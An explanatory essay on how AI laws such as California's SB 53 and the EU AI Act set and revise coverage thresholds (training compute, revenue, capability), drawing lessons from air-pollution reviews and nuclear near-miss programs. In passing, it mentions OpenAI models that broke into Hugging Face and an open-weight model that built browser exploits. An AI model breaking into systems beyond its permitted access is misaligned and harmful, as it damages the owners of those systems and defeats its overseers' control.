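*Training computation* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For language models, engineers usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

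Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of SB 53's. With the same amount of data, a model would need about 830 billion parameters to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the estimate. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would need 6 × 10^24 operations for the same amount of data, which is below both thresholds.

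Developers choose the size of the model and the amount of data before training starts, so they know early which laws will apply. SB 53 relies on this to cover a developer that has only begun a training run but intends to pass the threshold. The law also adds later training to the total, so a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it would be over the threshold.

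Outsiders have much more trouble finding out how much computation a model used. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 notable AI models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI have no computation estimate, including many of the newest leading models. Companies that run data centers could check some developers' figures. Without such checks, a threshold depends on developers assessing themselves honestly, and self-assessment has worked badly before. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many took no visible steps to comply.

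### Capability, money and users

A threshold based on what a model can do would be much more closely tied to harm. American law already sets this kind of threshold for children's products, which laboratories test for lead against a limit of 100 parts per million. A comparable AI threshold might be a score on a test of how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. But a developer can run the test only after training at least part of the model, and experts have not agreed on which tests to trust. The scores may also be less consistent than lead measurements, because two teams testing the same model may get different results if one gives it better tools.

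SB 53 requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds and publish them in their safety frameworks. The thresholds can then improve as testing improves, but each company chooses the standard by which people will judge it.

Revenue is far easier to measure, because a company knows last year's figure from its accounts. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting itself into smaller firms. Legislators added the revenue test to protect startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed $100 million in July 2025, and the threshold had risen to $500 million by September.

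Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not whether its models are dangerous. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties. It would probably be subject to AB 1's heaviest duties, because Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary says they apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

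Research spending is closer to the activity that creates the risk, but companies have more freedom in how they classify it. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn that its $1 billion test counts only research spending on models above 10^25 operations. A company could avoid the test by moving research to smaller models. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations, which favors companies with many kinds of chips.

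Using several measures can make a threshold harder to game. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* would apply to companies that meet at least two criteria from a list that includes a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending. A company just over one of these figures could adjust its accounts to get below it, but to get below several at once, it would usually have to shrink.

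Thresholds based on user numbers suit harms that grow as more people depend on a product. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets regulators consider whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a single user could be enough to release a pathogen. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so it had no public users. Developers also cannot easily count the users of an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

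### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(r)

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years. A model with that capability would then be well below SB 53's threshold and only just at the EU's.

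Threefold is at the low end of recent estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 takes less than seven months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an older estimate of twofold to sixfold, which gives 1.3 to 3.3 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability directly and found a median of about tenfold, or one year, but it had little data and describes the method as quite unreliable.

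Some of this measured progress may not help smaller training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. The benefits of both changes grow with the amount of computation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient.

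This probably slows the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 only somewhat, because both figures describe very large runs. It gives stronger reason to doubt that anyone will soon train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. *The Closing Window* predicts that thresholds based on computation would become unworkable in that case.

Even by the slowest of the newer estimates, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is fast compared with the pace of legislation. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which SB 53 adopted two years later. At that rate of decline, a capability that would have needed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed the order would need about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026, which is below every threshold in the table of laws.

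### Harmless models above the threshold and dangerous ones below it

Any threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Lowering it reduces the misses but covers more harmless models, and raising it does the reverse.

Harmless models can exceed a computation threshold because the amount of computation used in training varies greatly between types of model. A general-purpose video generator might use as much as a leading language model without being able to write malicious software. Covering a harmless model adds little burden under SB 53 if its developer has less than $500 million in revenue, because that developer mainly has to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The burden would be considerably greater under AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers.

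Dangerous models can stay below the threshold in several ways:

- *Computation after training*: a model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, and none of this counts as training. It is also getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.
- *Distillation*: a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. SB 53 counts modifications to an existing model, but the small model is a new one, so the large model's computation probably does not count toward its total.
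- *Smaller or open-weight models*: Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from repairs that had not yet reached users. A computation threshold would cover such a model only if its training was large enough, whatever it could do to a browser.

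In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. For now, the law encourages their developers to report critical safety incidents but does not require it.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training computation alone, and suggest that it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for models that deserve closer examination. This addresses the first kind of error well, because a capability test can clear the video generator, but it does nothing for the second, because nobody tests models that fall below the computation threshold.

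The EU can partly correct for a threshold that covers models without systemic risk or misses models that have it. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the company can argue that its model is an exception. Regulators can also designate a model below the threshold after considering its test results, data, users and other evidence, and a scientific panel can alert them to such models. SB 53 has no equivalent way to cover a dangerous model below its threshold of 10^26 operations.

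### Who may change the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law by adopting a *delegated act*, a measure it issues under authority granted in the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change.

California nearly gave a similar power to its attorney general. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, with annual updates starting by January 1, 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. Instead, the California Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the requirement has no end date.

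Replacing the figure is slower, and one that was right when the department chose it could be badly out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose the department recommends a new figure in January 2027, the legislature passes it that autumn, and it takes effect in January 2028. During that year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds at the threefold rate and by more than 98 percent at the sixtyfold rate.

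The attorney general's power would have solved only part of this problem, because it could have kept the law focused on the leading companies but could not have extended it to a small company with a dangerous model. The July text barred the attorney general from adding developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, without new legislation. If such developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only send the legislature a proposal.

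The Department of Technology faces a version of this difficulty. SB 53 requires it to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier" of AI development, but computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Our World in Data puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times the current threshold. The department could recommend raising the threshold to cover only the leading models, or lowering it, as AB 1 proposes, to keep covering the capabilities that worried legislators in 2025.

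The two aims probably need separate thresholds, because a single threshold will fail at one of them whether the legislature raises or lowers it. The threshold for the most demanding duties could rise as the leading developers use more computation, while a lower computation threshold or a capability test could trigger basic reporting for everyone else.

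## Rules written to be revised

Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, but the legislature can ignore them. Few laws require even regular recommendations. Legislators usually write a rule as if it were final and revisit it only after an accident or a change of government.

*Planned adaptation* is a more deliberate way to keep rules current. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, reserve the term for cases where officials have committed in advance to re-evaluate a rule from scratch and someone is systematically gathering new facts for them to use. A city would meet both conditions if it capped electric scooters at 15 miles an hour, promised to reconsider the cap in three years and paid hospitals to record scooter injuries in the meantime.

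Several other ways of coping with change are easy to confuse with planned adaptation:

- *Future-proof drafting* uses words broad enough to cover inventions that do not exist yet. The city would regulate "small powered vehicles" and hope never to reopen the rule.
- *Ad hoc amendment* changes a rule when events force the issue, for example after a fatal crash makes the news.
- A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. They have to make a decision, but they can renew the rule or let it lapse without having learned anything.
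- A *regulatory sandbox* lets a few firms test products under supervision, with temporary relief from some obligations. It produces evidence, but nobody has necessarily promised to reconsider the general rule.

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have since copied it, according to Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*. The EU's AI Act is the first European law to require member states to set up sandboxes. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues doubt that the results will reach the people who write the rules. One firm's test is too small to justify changing a law, so someone has to pool the results of many tests. The Act spreads that work across many bodies without a clear technical basis for combining their data. Firms also hesitate to take part because relief under the AI Act may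 not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as medical device rules.

### Four premises

The case for planned adaptation depends on four premises: knowledge will improve, officials can gather it in time, they can change rules at a tolerable cost, and the changes will follow the evidence.

The premise that knowledge will improve looks safe for ordinary regulation, because first forecasts are often wrong. *Evidence-First Regulation*, a September 2026 proposal from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, cites a review of thirteen rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For nearly 70 percent of them, firms complied differently than the agency had expected. With AI, however, old knowledge loses value while new knowledge accumulates. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) gives several reasons: systems encounter data unlike their test data, users change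 their behavior in response to the systems, and AI agents alter the environment they work in. A regulator could learn a great deal each year about last year's models and still know little about the current ones. Regulators also cannot wait to learn from a first failure if it would be irreversible.

Even useful evidence may arrive too late, because an audit examines one version of a model and the provider may replace that version the following month. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, considered whether regulators could rely on providers to announce such changes in advance. In both cases it could check, the providers had not kept to their own notice periods. Two cases are not many, but they are a reason to put notice periods in law. The study also suggests auditing a whole class of models instead of one, so that the results stay relevant for longer.

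Changing a rule costs money too. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets for writing new rules were already stretched and that they couldn't afford to re-examine old ones. An agency that reverses itself can also look weak. McCray and colleagues expected outside groups to be more interested in revising rules, since both industry and its critics complain about existing ones, but found no organized support there either. They speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear having to fight better-funded opponents again at every review.

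The premise that changes will follow the evidence is probably the weakest. Industry could flood a review with technical material that officials cannot check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses did not supply more technical information or cite formal literature more often than other commenters, so the comments alone gave little support to the theory of regulatory capture. That is mildly reassuring, though companies can lobby officials in private. They can also try to postpone a rule by calling for more evidence, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s.

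### Five programs out of 32

McCray and colleagues wanted to know how often US agencies practice planned adaptation, mainly in health, safety and environmental regulation. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton had all told agencies to review their existing rules, which should have produced many examples. But only Bush's 1992 initiative, which gave agencies 90 days to examine all their rules, left a public account of its results. In a summary of the reports from nearly 40 agencies, the researchers found eleven programs worth examining. Lawyers and officials suggested twelve more, and the researchers added nine government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32.

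The researchers then checked whether each initiative had happened and had substantively changed rules, and more than half failed this test. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. They also found no sign that the aviation regulator had carried out its plan to ask the public to nominate its "worst three" rules.

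Other initiatives were real but met only one of the two conditions. In cases of *changing without learning*, an agency altered or dropped rules without a concerted effort to find out their effects. In cases of *learning without changing*, an agency studied a rule's effects but left the rule alone. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of evaluations of its past rules, but its staff did not know of any that had led to an adjustment.

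Five programs passed:

- *Air pollution*: the EPA reviews its limits on six common pollutants against the latest science.
- *Aircraft safety*: an independent board investigates accidents and recommends changes to the regulator.
- *Drug safety*: the Food and Drug Administration watches for side effects after a drug goes on sale.
- *Human nutrition*: expert panels update the recommended daily allowances that appear on food labels.
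- *Animal nutrition*: expert panels do the same for some 30 species, and states apply the results to animal feed.

Five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate, because the search was informal and may have missed programs. The five also vary in quality. McCray and colleagues call the drug program a weak form of planned adaptation because it relied on busy doctors to suspect their own prescriptions and file a report. The nutrition panels had lost their steady funding and met only when someone could find enough sponsors.

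Aircraft safety is a much stronger case, although it has no review schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It has made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transportation, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of them. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice.

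In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. They stress that an expected review gives people a reason to do the research. Few will pay to find out whether a rule's assumptions were right if everyone believes the rule is permanent.

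### Fifty years of particle limits

The air pollution program is the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review its national limits every five years, a detail that legislators added at the last minute. Each review has four steps:

1. The agency's research staff summarize what scientists know about the pollutant's effects on people.
2. A committee of outside specialists checks that the summary is sound and up to date.
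3. Policy staff consider whether the evidence supports a different limit.
4. The head of the agency proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues the final rule.

Controlling particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in the air, accounts for an estimated two-thirds, roughly, of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation. That figure is the product of two estimates. The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of the measured benefits to clean air rules, and another analyst attributed 90 percent of the benefits of those rules to controlling particles. McCray and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain.

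| Year | Decision on particles |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Limits on airborne particles of all sizes |
| 1987 | Limits apply to particles up to 10 micrometers across |
| 1997 | First limits for particles up to 2.5 micrometers: a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and 65 for a single day |
| 2006 | Daily limit falls to 35, yearly limit stays at 15 |
| 2012 | Yearly limit falls to 12 |
| 2020 | No change |
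| 2024 | Yearly limit falls to 9 |

The review that ended in 1997 was late, so the American Lung Association sued, and a federal court ordered the agency to finish it. New studies had linked the smallest particles to early deaths. Most of the outside specialists supported a separate limit for them but disagreed about where to set it, so the head of the agency had to choose. Industry groups challenged the result, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency must set such limits without considering cost. Congress meanwhile paid for more particle research than the agency had requested. The research became a ten-year program, with guidance from the National Academies, to answer questions for the next reviews.

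These reviews changed what the agency regulated as well as how strictly. It first regulated visible smoke and eventually particles far too small to see. McCray and colleagues ask whether that would have happened as readily, or as fast, without mandatory reviews. We can't test this, but without them the rules would not have required anyone to check the limit on total dust, which was the wrong thing to measure.

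The agency has never kept to the schedule for long. After 1997, the next three decisions took nine, six and eight years. McCray and colleagues think a longer cycle might be adequate, given the pace of the science. Courts have also reviewed the quality of the decisions, and in 2009 a federal appeals court sent back the 2006 yearly limit because the agency had not adequately explained why the limit protected public health.

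Recent decisions have followed elections more closely than the schedule. The agency kept the limit at 12 under President Trump in 2020, then cut it to 9 under President Biden in 2024 after reconsidering much the same evidence along with some newer studies. In November 2025, with Trump back in office, it asked an appeals court to strike down the new limit, arguing that the previous administration had made the change without the full review.

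Science alone could not have settled the choice between 12 and 9, because someone has to decide how much remaining harm is acceptable. *Evidence-First Regulation* criticizes the reviews for burying such value judgments in the scientific record and for happening on a schedule instead of when conditions change. It also notes that most agencies lack the legal authority to conduct similar reviews.

### Eight European laws

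Schrepel (2026), a legal scholar in Amsterdam, used 14 criteria in four groups to examine how far the EU had built revision into eight digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024. The laws cover subjects from online platforms and computer chips to cybersecurity and AI.

| Group | What most of the laws had | What most of them lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data on the law's effects | Real-time data and reports that computers can process |
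| Triggers | Set review dates, typically every three to five years | Indicators that show when a change is due |
| Means of change | Broad scope for amending almost any provision | A quick way to change core definitions |
| Institutional learning | Advisory bodies and some consultation | A body with the job of proposing changes |

The Digital Services Act did best on monitoring because it gives regulators direct electronic access to data from the largest online platforms. Only the Chips Act and the AI Act set out indicators in any detail. The Chips Act's indicators, such as the amount of venture capital going to small chip firms, feed into an annual report but do not trigger a review. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require a review until 2030.

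Schrepel also objects that only the European Commission can start a revision under any of the eight laws, so national regulators cannot act on the evidence they have. This is correct, but the restriction comes mainly from the EU's treaties, which give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing legislation. Schrepel suggests letting a group of member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population petition for a review, which would be compatible with the treaties if the Commission kept the final say over proposals.

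A more basic limitation is that the study scores what the laws provide for, not what officials do. McCray's six unconfirmed review cycles would have scored well. Real-time data is also more useful for some risks than others. It would help a regulator notice that a platform was removing too many posts, but would probably add little to what officials know about a catastrophe that has never happened.

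### The EU AI Act

The AI Act shows why broad drafting is not enough. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose. It placed strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants, and few on low-risk ones, such as those for recommending songs. The draft avoided naming particular techniques so that it would not go out of date.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still debating the draft of the EU's AI Act. The same underlying model could help with a diagnosis, write a poem or produce software, so it didn't fit into a single class based on its purpose. Lawmakers had to add a chapter for general-purpose models, with duties that depend on a model's capability, estimated from the computation used to train it. Schrepel argues that reinterpreting the old categories could not have achieved the same result, and that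 the EU avoided this problem only because it had not yet adopted the law.

The Act that emerged in 2024 has an unusually full set of review duties, which the European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out:

- *Every year*, the Commission must assess whether to change the list of high-risk uses and the list of prohibited practices, and report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. This duty lasts until at least August 2029.
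- *By August 2028*, it must report on whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list, on the transparency rules and on supervision, and then again every four years. It must also evaluate whether the AI Office, its own supervisory unit, has enough power and resources.
- *By August 2029*, it must report on the Act as a whole, and then again every four years.
- *By August 2031*, it must assess how well authorities have enforced the Act.

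These duties clearly meet the first condition for planned adaptation but only partly meet the second. The AI Office must develop a method for evaluating risk levels, and national authorities must give the Commission information on request, but the Act includes nothing comparable to the ten-year research program on particles.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), a shorter article, makes the EU AI Act look more rigid than it is. It says that Article 112 allows the Commission to propose amendments when technology changes but does not require it to. Article 112 says the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose them, though the difference is modest because the Commission itself judges what is necessary. The article also wrongly claims that the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list but cannot remove them. *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu,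 allows removal if a system no longer poses significant risks and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection. A cautious official might still read the second condition as a reason to remove nothing.

The first major revision did not come from this timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the *digital omnibus*, before most of the duties for high-risk systems had begun to apply. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. It made several kinds of change:

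- It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as education and law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.
- It banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2, 2026. A system not intended for this is also illegal if the result is foreseeable and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions.
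- It replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning.
- It told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product-safety law gives equal protection, so that companies can skip some of the AI Act's requirements.

The official reasons for the delay were that the technical standards companies needed to comply, and the national authorities that would supervise them, were not ready on time. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review, report that commentators also attributed the delay to pressure from the Trump administration, and that civil society groups feared for protections they had worked hard to win. Both explanations may be true, since the late standards were a real problem but also a convenient justification for delay.

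The delay was mostly an ad hoc amendment by McCray's test. Officials had learned about the cost of preparing for the rules, but nobody could know whether the high-risk duties protected people, because those duties had never applied. The ban on sexual images comes closer to planned adaptation, because the omnibus refers to the duty to keep the list of prohibited practices under review and cites the spread of "nudification" apps as a new development.

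The omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, which also casts some doubt on Schrepel's claim that an adopted AI Act could not have coped with ChatGPT. But governments usually agree more easily on a postponement than on a new chapter of duties, so a late response to ChatGPT would probably have taken much longer.

### Deciding in advance what to learn

*Evidence-First Regulation* proposes requiring agencies to plan how they will learn from a rule when they first write it. An agency would sort each question into one of three *decision states*: things it can estimate now, things it can learn only by watching the rule in operation, and value judgments that no data will settle. For a rule requiring outside audits of AI systems that screen job applicants, the agency could estimate the price of an audit from similar work. It could learn whether audits catch unfair systems only from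 experience. How much unfairness to tolerate for the sake of cheaper hiring is a value judgment.

The proposal adds four tools. Under "adequacy over precision", analysts stop refining a forecast when further work would add little information. An "adaptive statement" lists what the agency will measure after the rule takes effect. A "decision-rule table" sets out the value judgments openly, so that critics can dispute them without having to dispute the science. A "review spine" sets dates for comparing the forecasts with what happened.

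Publishing the list of measurements is probably the most useful part, because researchers and companies could start collecting the right data years before the review, and anyone could check whether the agency had done what it promised. The weakness is that the reviews would not be binding. An agency could hold every review on time, find that its audits caught nothing, and still leave the rule unchanged, much as the highway safety agency did with its evaluations.

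*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a method that Dutch researchers developed for water management, goes further by planning the responses as well. Planners list the available actions and estimate the conditions under which each would stop working, called its *tipping point*. They then choose something to measure and a trigger that leaves enough time to prepare the next action:

trigger = tipping point − (rate of change × preparation time)

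Suppose a sea wall works until the sea has risen 60 centimeters, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises one centimeter a year, planners have to start the replacement when the sea has risen 40 centimeters. If it rises two centimeters a year, they have to start at 20 centimeters.

London's flood defenses are the best-known example. England's Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. It set out several courses of action for different amounts of sea-level rise, rather than committing the agency to a giant new barrier that the city might never need. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defenses and how often the existing Thames Barrier has to close. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The 2023 update moved the date for raising the riverside defenses upstream of the barrier forward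 from 2065 to 2050. The agency also plans to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the barrier, so that the work is finished by 2070.

The method suits London because the sea rises slowly, gauges measure it accurately and one agency is clearly responsible for responding. AI regulators lack all three advantages, but the formula still shows how early they would have to act. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year and a legislature takes two years to change a threshold, the legislature has to begin while the capability still needs nine times as much computation as the threshold. Regulators could also plan responses to specific test results. For instance, a government could decide now that laboratories selling custom DNA must check their customers once any freely downloadable model gives expert-level help with dangerous viruses. Officials would then argue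 about whether a model had passed the test, but the response would already be designed.

### The objection from legal certainty

A revisable rule makes it harder for companies to plan, even if nobody ever revises it. A firm that needs four years to develop a medical device wants to know which rules will apply when the device is ready. If the rules do change, a small firm may have no lawyer to follow the changes. Easy revision also risks giving officials arbitrary power, because they could change a rule to hurt a company they dislike.

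Schrepel replies that a law can set out in advance how it will change. The EU's top court has held that rules must let people "know precisely the extent of the obligations imposed on them", but Schrepel argues that this does not require the rules to stay the same. Companies can prepare if a law states when reviews will happen, which indicators will prompt a change and what procedure officials must follow. Schrepel adds that outdated rules also create uncertainty, because firms have to guess whether anyone will enforce them.

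The EU had a chance to try this with the omnibus. According to a Fudan University summary of the negotiations, the Commission proposed a flexible trigger, under which the high-risk duties would begin once standards and other tools were ready. The proposal also set final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 in case they never were. Parliament and the Council rejected the trigger and kept only the dates, the law firm A&O Shearman reported during the talks.

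Their preference for fixed dates is understandable, because otherwise companies would have known the procedure but not the date, which depended on a decision by the Commission. But the duties can no longer begin early if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates can also change. The original Act set a date of August 2, 2026, and the amendment that postponed it took effect only six days before then. A company that had gambled on a delay therefore saved some of the money that a company preparing on time had already spent.

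Schrepel's reply is incomplete because people can know how a rule may change without knowing what it will require. A legislature could reduce that uncertainty by choosing triggers that anyone can observe, guaranteeing a period of notice and limiting how far officials may move a requirement at one time. For example, a law could let a regulator lower a computation threshold by no more than a factor of ten in any year, with six months' notice. Long notice adds little risk when the danger grows slowly, as with rising sea levels. But for AI models that gain new abilities every few months, a year's notice could leave the public unprotected for several generations of models.

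## Learning before the first catastrophe

American reviews of air-pollution limits could draw on new evidence because dirty air harms people every year. Catastrophic risks provide no such steady supply. The difficulty can take the form of an argument with three premises:

1. Officials need strong evidence of a danger before they can justify a strict rule.
2. Strong evidence comes only from real events.
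3. A catastrophic risk produces no informative events before the catastrophe itself.

If all three premises are true, officials cannot justify a strict rule until the catastrophe has happened, and by then much of the harm may be permanent. Near-miss analysis and confidential reporting depend on the third premise being false, because they are used to find smaller failures that come before a catastrophe. Scenario exercises and simulations depend on the second being false, and the precautionary principle depends on the first being false.

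### How little a clean record proves

A company might object that its record is evidence too, since its product has run many times without going wrong. Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failure and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

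(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent. A product that fails 1 percent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300 trials. If customers used it 10,000 times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. The true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. The company would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

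Even this result depends on every trial testing the same system. If the company ran 30 trials on each of ten successive versions, the current version has only 30 clean trials and its bound is about 10 percent. A newly released version has no trials, so its record sets no bound. Engineers can count the older trials only if they have another reason to think the new version is at least as safe. That is hardest to argue when the new version can do more. For example, the records of AI models that could not design a pathogen provide almost no evidence about the safety of the first model that can.

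### Estimating how close a reactor came to an accident

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, without damaging the core. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators did not realize it in time to prevent a partial meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979 to learn from events like the one at Davis-Besse.

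NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants must report certain events, and a national laboratory reads 100 to 200 of these reports a year and screens out about 85 percent. For events that need detailed study, NRC analysts use a computer model of the plant that traces the combinations of broken equipment and human error that could damage the core. They enter the failures that occurred, leave other equipment at its usual failure rate, and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged.

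When something upsets a reactor, such as a loss of grid power, analysts estimate the chance that core damage would follow. When equipment is out of order but nothing else goes wrong, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

In a simplified example, a plant loses grid power while one of its two emergency generators is broken. If the other generator fails in 1 of 50 attempts, and operators then fail to restore power in time in 1 of 5 cases, the chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/5, or 4 in 1,000. If both generators had been available and failed independently, the chance would have been 8 in 100,000. The broken generator made core damage fifty times as likely, although the core was unharmed in both cases.

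| Estimated chance of core damage | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which goes into annual reports to Congress |

For events that upset the reactor, the lowest cut-off can be higher than one in a million, so that routine shutdowns don't count.

Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified ten precursors that year, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total estimated risk. A simple count of near misses would have given all 74 the same weight.

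### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse was also the site of the most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, where boric acid from leaking coolant had corroded the steel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, notes that they found it by chance. The hole went through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, to hold in the pressurized coolant.

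That autumn, the plant's owner found two more faults. After a leak, debris could have blocked the intake that recirculates cooling water or disabled the high-pressure pumps. If the lid had burst, the emergency cooling might therefore have failed too. NRC (2004) estimated that the combined faults had a 6-in-1,000 chance of damaging the core in the year before the discovery. When analysts varied their assumptions, the estimate ranged from about 2 to 30 in 1,000. These figures are not the chance of a radiation release, because the containment building was intact.

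The NRC's inspection program had graded the same faults separately, as red, yellow and white, the three most serious of its four colors. The estimate for the faults combined was much higher than the separate estimates because a burst lid is far more dangerous when the backup cooling is also unreliable.

The precursor program did not find the hole, and it published its estimate two and a half years after the hole was discovered. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. It also found that NRC inspectors had known of earlier signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognized their importance.

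The response was substantial once the hole was found. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, inspections became stricter, and many plants then installed lids made with more crack-resistant alloys. The NRC also carried out all five of GAO's recommendations, including one for a clearer process for deciding when to shut down a plant.

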